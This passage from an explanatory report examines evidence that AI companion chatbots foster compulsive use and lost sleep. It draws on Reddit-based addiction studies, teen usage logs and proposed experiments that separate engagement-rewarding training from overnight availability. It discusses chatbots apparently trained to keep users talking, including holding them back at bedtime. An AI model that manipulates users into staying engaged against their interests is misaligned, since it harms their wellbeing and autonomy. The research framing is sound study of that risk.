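The trials in the last section asked people to chat for a few minutes a day, so they were very unlikely to keep anyone up at night. Evidence about users who can't stop talking to a chatbot, or who stay up doing so, comes mainly from their own accounts and from logs of phone use. Researchers have seldom traced these effects to a cause.

### Reddit posts about chatbot addiction

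*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the University of British Columbia research that drew attention to Character.AI's account-deletion message. The team searched 14 Reddit forums for discussions of chatbot addiction. A program ranked each forum's posts by how closely they matched a search phrase, and the lead researcher screened the top 100. Adding popular comments brought the total to 794 entries, and the team kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use.

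In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues at Drexel University searched a single forum, r/CharacterAI, for words such as "addict", "attach", "craving" and "quit". GPT-4o mini then narrowed 5,535 posts to 497 that seemed to come from 13-to-17-year-olds. The researchers removed irrelevant posts by hand, leaving 318.

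Both groups compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The last column gives the most common example of each sign in the Drexel posts.

| Sign | UBC study (197 entries with symptoms) | Drexel study (all 318 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (it dominates a person's thoughts) | 55.3% | Attachment to bots, 13.5% |
| Conflict with the rest of life | 32.0% | Frustration with own use, 18.9% |
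| Relapse | 22.8% | Quitting and returning, 4.7% |
| Withdrawal | 19.3% | Upset by changes to the app, 6.9% |
| Use to change one's mood | 14.2% | Feeling better, 4.1% |
| Tolerance (needing more for the same effect) | Not found in its usual form | Use that "started out innocent", 4.1% |

The UBC percentages are higher partly because they leave out entries with no symptoms. Out of all 334 entries, salience appeared in about 33%. Some of the Drexel matches are loose, since being upset by an update isn't quite withdrawal. Both groups found their posts by searching for words like "addiction", so signs of addiction were likely to appear in them.

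These accounts are still good evidence that compulsive use exists. Many writers said they wanted to stop but reinstalled the app after deleting it. This fits the definition used here, whether or not a doctor would call it an addiction.

Neither group counted reports of lost sleep separately. In the UBC study, lost sleep appears in two accounts in an appendix. One person talked to bots until the early morning despite having work a few hours later. The other would promise to stop for the night and then notice that hours had passed. A teenager in the Drexel study wrote that their sleep schedule and meals had suffered. Another was afraid to sleep because an update might remove a companion by morning.

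These samples can't show how common any of this is. The Drexel posts came from 291 accounts in a forum with over 2.5 million members, but that ratio doesn't measure the share of members with a problem, because many people with a problem never post about it and the search caught only certain words. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that their sample may over-represent people who recognise their overreliance and choose to share it.

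The posts contain some hints about causes. In the UBC study, 93 entries that fitted one of the researchers' three types of addiction also mentioned a design feature. Of these, 32 mentioned being able to customise the chatbot, 27 its limitless possibilities, 18 its agreeableness and 12 its constant availability. Availability points to a deployment effect, while agreeableness could come from training on users' ratings. Customisation and endless variety might come with any capable model in an app that lets people invent characters. But users can't observe the reward signal used in training, so their posts can't test the suggestion in UBC News's headline that addiction "might be by design".

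Some teenagers also explained why they had cut down. New friends, partners or other company helped in 18 of the Drexel posts, and in 17 the writer had lost interest because the app had become too censored. A lack of company and what the app offered both seem to have affected how much they used it, though these numbers are small.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues against treating heavy chatbot use as an addiction. It notes that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that researchers had already built at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such a scale can make a habit look like an illness, since someone who thinks about ChatGPT often and would miss it may score highly even if it does her no harm. The paper argues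 that calling heavy use an addiction should require convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control.

Shen and colleagues respond to this criticism by pointing to the Reddit posts they studied, in which people describe neglected work, failed attempts to quit and physical distress. The posts show that some people experience their use as harmful and hard to control, but not how severe the impairment was, how long it lasted, or whether another condition explained it. A single post can seldom establish everything the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder require, which is impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm, typically over 12 months. In the UBC study, 24 of the entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, a habit of excessive fantasy that may have begun long before the person used a chatbot.

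There is no official diagnosis for compulsive AI use, but *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review of "problematic artificial intelligence use", finds that researchers often apply the addiction framework. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews possible mechanisms, such as emotional attachment and instant reinforcement, without claiming that the problem is an established disorder. That caution seems right on present evidence. The label is also of limited help in finding the cause, because training could select for a mild habit, while a severe addiction could be a side effect.

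People can also come to depend on a chatbot simply because it is useful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners about language models at work. Most described what the researchers call functional dependence, meaning that the tools had become part of their routine because they saved time. Some turned to a model before documentation or colleagues but still checked its output. Fewer reported emotional attachment or trouble moderating their use. The survey was designed to describe a range of experiences, so it can't show how common they are either.

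This meaning of "dependence" is broader than the one used here, which requires distress or difficulty functioning without the system. But the broader kind can lead to the narrower one. An engineer who lets a model write all her tests may eventually find it hard to write them herself. If the company trained the model only to produce correct code, her lost skill is a side effect. If the company chooses versions by how many people return each day, and she returns because she can no longer manage alone, her lost skill raises the number used to choose versions.

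### What "up to 22% of teenagers" means

In November 2026, Screenagers' *Chatbots Are in Our Kids' Beds (Literally)* summarised a study as finding that as many as 22% of teenagers had opened AI apps between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. at least once in seven months. This figure is easy to misread as the share of teenagers who are up chatting on a typical night.

The figure comes from Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*. They analysed records collected between September 2024 and April 2025 from 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. The children's parents had installed a monitoring app called Aura, which logged typing in chatbot apps and network traffic for ChatGPT.

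| Age | Any night-time use | At least three minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 13–14 | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| 15–17 | 22.2% | 14.9% |

"Any use" meant at least one minute of typing, so a 17-year-old who asked ChatGPT about her homework at 10:05 one evening would be among the 22%. Night-time use averaged 0.56 minutes (about 34 seconds) a night among all the young people who used these apps. But one of them averaged 84 minutes, and the group average doesn't describe heavy users like her.

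Other phone use takes up far more of the night. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) reports that 657 American adolescents averaged 50.1 minutes on their phones between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., more than 65% of it on social media. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, 80% of Android users in a large American cohort had used an app between midnight and 5 a.m. on a weeknight. The samples and hours differ, so these figures show only the rough scale. A teenager who gives up a chatbot at midnight may well open TikTok instead and get no more sleep.

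The Aura figures could be too low for chatbots today because they end in April 2025 and count typing time, which misses much of the time people spend reading replies. Families who install a monitoring app may also be stricter about phones at night, or may have installed it because of a problem. The team's follow-up, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), lists Aura among its affiliations and sorts text typed by 3,363 young people into themes. Splitting those themes by hour would help show whether night-time chats are mostly about homework, companionship or worry.

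### People who were already awake

Maheux and colleagues didn't measure sleep. Even if they had found that young people who chat at night sleep less, the chats could be either a cause or a result of the lost sleep. A boy quoted by Screenagers goes to ChatGPT at two in the morning because it will let him vent. If his worries woke him, the chatbot may have kept him up longer, made no difference, or helped him get back to sleep. Maheux has called for research that follows young people over time to find out whether vulnerable ones seek out AI or whether AI contributes to later problems (Contemporary Pediatrics, February 2026).

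An invented example shows how large a misleading difference can be. In a group of 100 people, 20 sleep badly and get six hours a night, while the other 80 get eight. Half of the bad sleepers and a tenth of the good ones use a chatbot at night, and it has no effect on anyone's sleep. The 18 night-time users average 6.9 hours and the other 82 average 7.8, a difference of 52 minutes that arises because a larger share of the users are bad sleepers.

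Phone records can help show whether the wakefulness or the chat came first. If someone's phone has been idle since eleven and she opens a chatbot at two, she probably woke up first. If she has been chatting since ten, the conversation is more likely to have kept her awake. But some studies, such as *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring*, use phone inactivity to estimate sleep. That would be a poor measure here because it would count any night-time chat as lost sleep, even if the user was already lying awake.

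Wearable devices could measure how an ordinary chatbot affects its users' sleep. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback* reports a pilot trial in which high school footballers wore Fitbit wristbands and GPT-4o wrote feedback based on their sleep data, but that feedback was meant to improve their sleep.

Chatbots built to improve sleep at least show that using a chatbot doesn't have to reduce it. *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot* found that people reported better sleep after two weeks with one, though this was not a randomised trial and only 41% of participants kept to the programme. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review that covers two earlier studies of sleep, found no consistent benefit. In one of those studies, the proportion of short sleepers rose by 6%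 after four weeks.

Character.AI created a possible natural experiment when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Researchers with sleep records from before and after could compare 17-year-old users, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. If the younger group began to sleep longer and the older group didn't, access had probably been reducing their sleep. Some younger users will have moved to other apps, which would hide part of the effect. Because both groups had used the same models, the comparison couldn't show whether the models' training caused the lost sleep.

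### An experiment on training and opening hours

An experiment has to vary both training and availability to separate their effects. A developer would train two copies of a chatbot with the same data and settings, but only one copy's reward would include a point whenever the user continues the conversation, much like Chai's continuation label. Each copy would run in two versions of the app, one open all night and one closed from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. except for a page of crisis contacts.

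Researchers would randomly assign adult volunteers to the four combinations, without telling them which model they had, and measure their sleep with wristbands for a week before and six weeks after. They should keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who use a rival chatbot at night. Excluding those people would remove the most determined night-time users from only some of the groups, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

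The results might look like this, in invented average minutes of sleep a night:

| | Open all night | Closed overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing not rewarded | 420 | 440 |
| Continuing rewarded | 390 | 435 |

The main effect of each change is its average effect across both versions of the other:

training effect = ½ × [(390 − 420) + (435 − 440)] = −17.5 minutes

closing effect = ½ × [(440 − 420) + (435 − 390)] = +32.5 minutes

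The interaction is the difference between what closing overnight does for one model and what it does for the other:

interaction = (435 − 390) − (440 − 420) = +25 minutes.

The main effects alone would be misleading because the effect of rewarding continuation depends on overnight access. It reduces sleep by 30 minutes when the app is open all night but by only 5 when it closes, so the average of 17.5 describes neither case. Breaking down the 50-minute difference between the best and worst groups is clearer. Overnight access reduces sleep by 20 minutes even with the ordinary model, which is a deployment effect. The changed reward reduces it by 5 minutes even when the app closes overnight, perhaps because evening chats run later. The remaining 25 minutes are lost only when both are present, so the company could recover them by changing either the reward or the opening hours.

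Finding an interaction takes more people than finding a main effect. If individuals' average sleep varies with a standard deviation of 40 minutes after adjusting for the first week, 100 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 8 minutes for each main effect and 16 for the interaction. The study would probably detect an interaction of 25 minutes but would probably miss one of 10. The developer should also train several copies with each reward, because copies trained with the same reward can differ by chance.

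A fifth group with no chatbot would show whether the closed version still reduces sleep. Training a chatbot that may keep people up would be ethically awkward, so the volunteers would have to know the risk, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping early.

### Does bedtime change the score?

In these figures, training reduces users' sleep by up to 30 minutes, but the loss could still be a by-product of longer conversations. To find out, one can test whether the reward model or the trained chatbot behaves differently when a user mentions bedtime.

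The test has to hold conversation length constant, or it will only show again that long chats score well. People usually mention bed at the end of a long evening, so the researchers should start from one saved conversation and change only the last message, so that the user says she has to go either to lunch or to bed. They then score two replies to each version, one that tries to keep her talking and one that lets her go. Earlier live tests should have shown that both replies lead to the same total number of further messages, whether she sends them right away or the next time she opens the app.

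| Invented scores | Holds her back | Lets her go | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for lunch | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Leaving for bed, no special treatment | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Leaving for bed, special treatment | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The difference at lunch may come from warmth, wording or a preference for messages that arrive at once. Only the extra 0.15 in the last row is specific to bedtime. The researchers could repeat the test on the chatbots by having each copy answer both versions many times. If the copy rewarded for continuation was more likely to press users to stay at bedtime than at lunch, and the other copy wasn't, the reward would probably be the cause.

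A larger difference at bedtime wouldn't prove that lost sleep itself was selected for, because the reward model might overestimate how long people keep chatting after a reply that delays them at night. The company would also have to show that lost sleep raises the score, which it could test by paying half of a group of users to be in bed by eleven, as proposed earlier. Finding no difference at bedtime would be good evidence that training doesn't single out people who are going to bed. But a chatbot that delays everyone at every hour could still have won an A/B test partly because its tired users wrote more.

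### Records that only companies have

Outside researchers can measure sleep, and they can run the whole experiment on an openly available model, much as Kirk and colleagues did when they steered Llama. That would show what rewarding continuation can do to people's sleep, but not what any company's training has done. Outsiders don't know what a company rewarded or how heavily, and they can't score replies with its reward model or retrain its chatbot with one part of the reward removed.

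Companies also have records from live use of when each message arrived, which version of the chatbot replied, and whether people who stayed up late came back more often the next day. They have the results of the A/B tests behind each launch and could check whether the winning version's extra messages came at noon or at 2 a.m. But they don't usually know how users slept, so the best version of the experiment would need both a company's models and sleep data from wristbands worn by volunteers.

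A company could start by using outages to test whether tiredness increases chatbot use. When a chatbot goes down at midnight, some users will go to sleep earlier. If affected users then write less over the following days than similar users in a region without the outage, tiredness may have been increasing their use. Some would write less only because the outage annoyed them, so the company should also compare midnight outages with equally long ones at noon.
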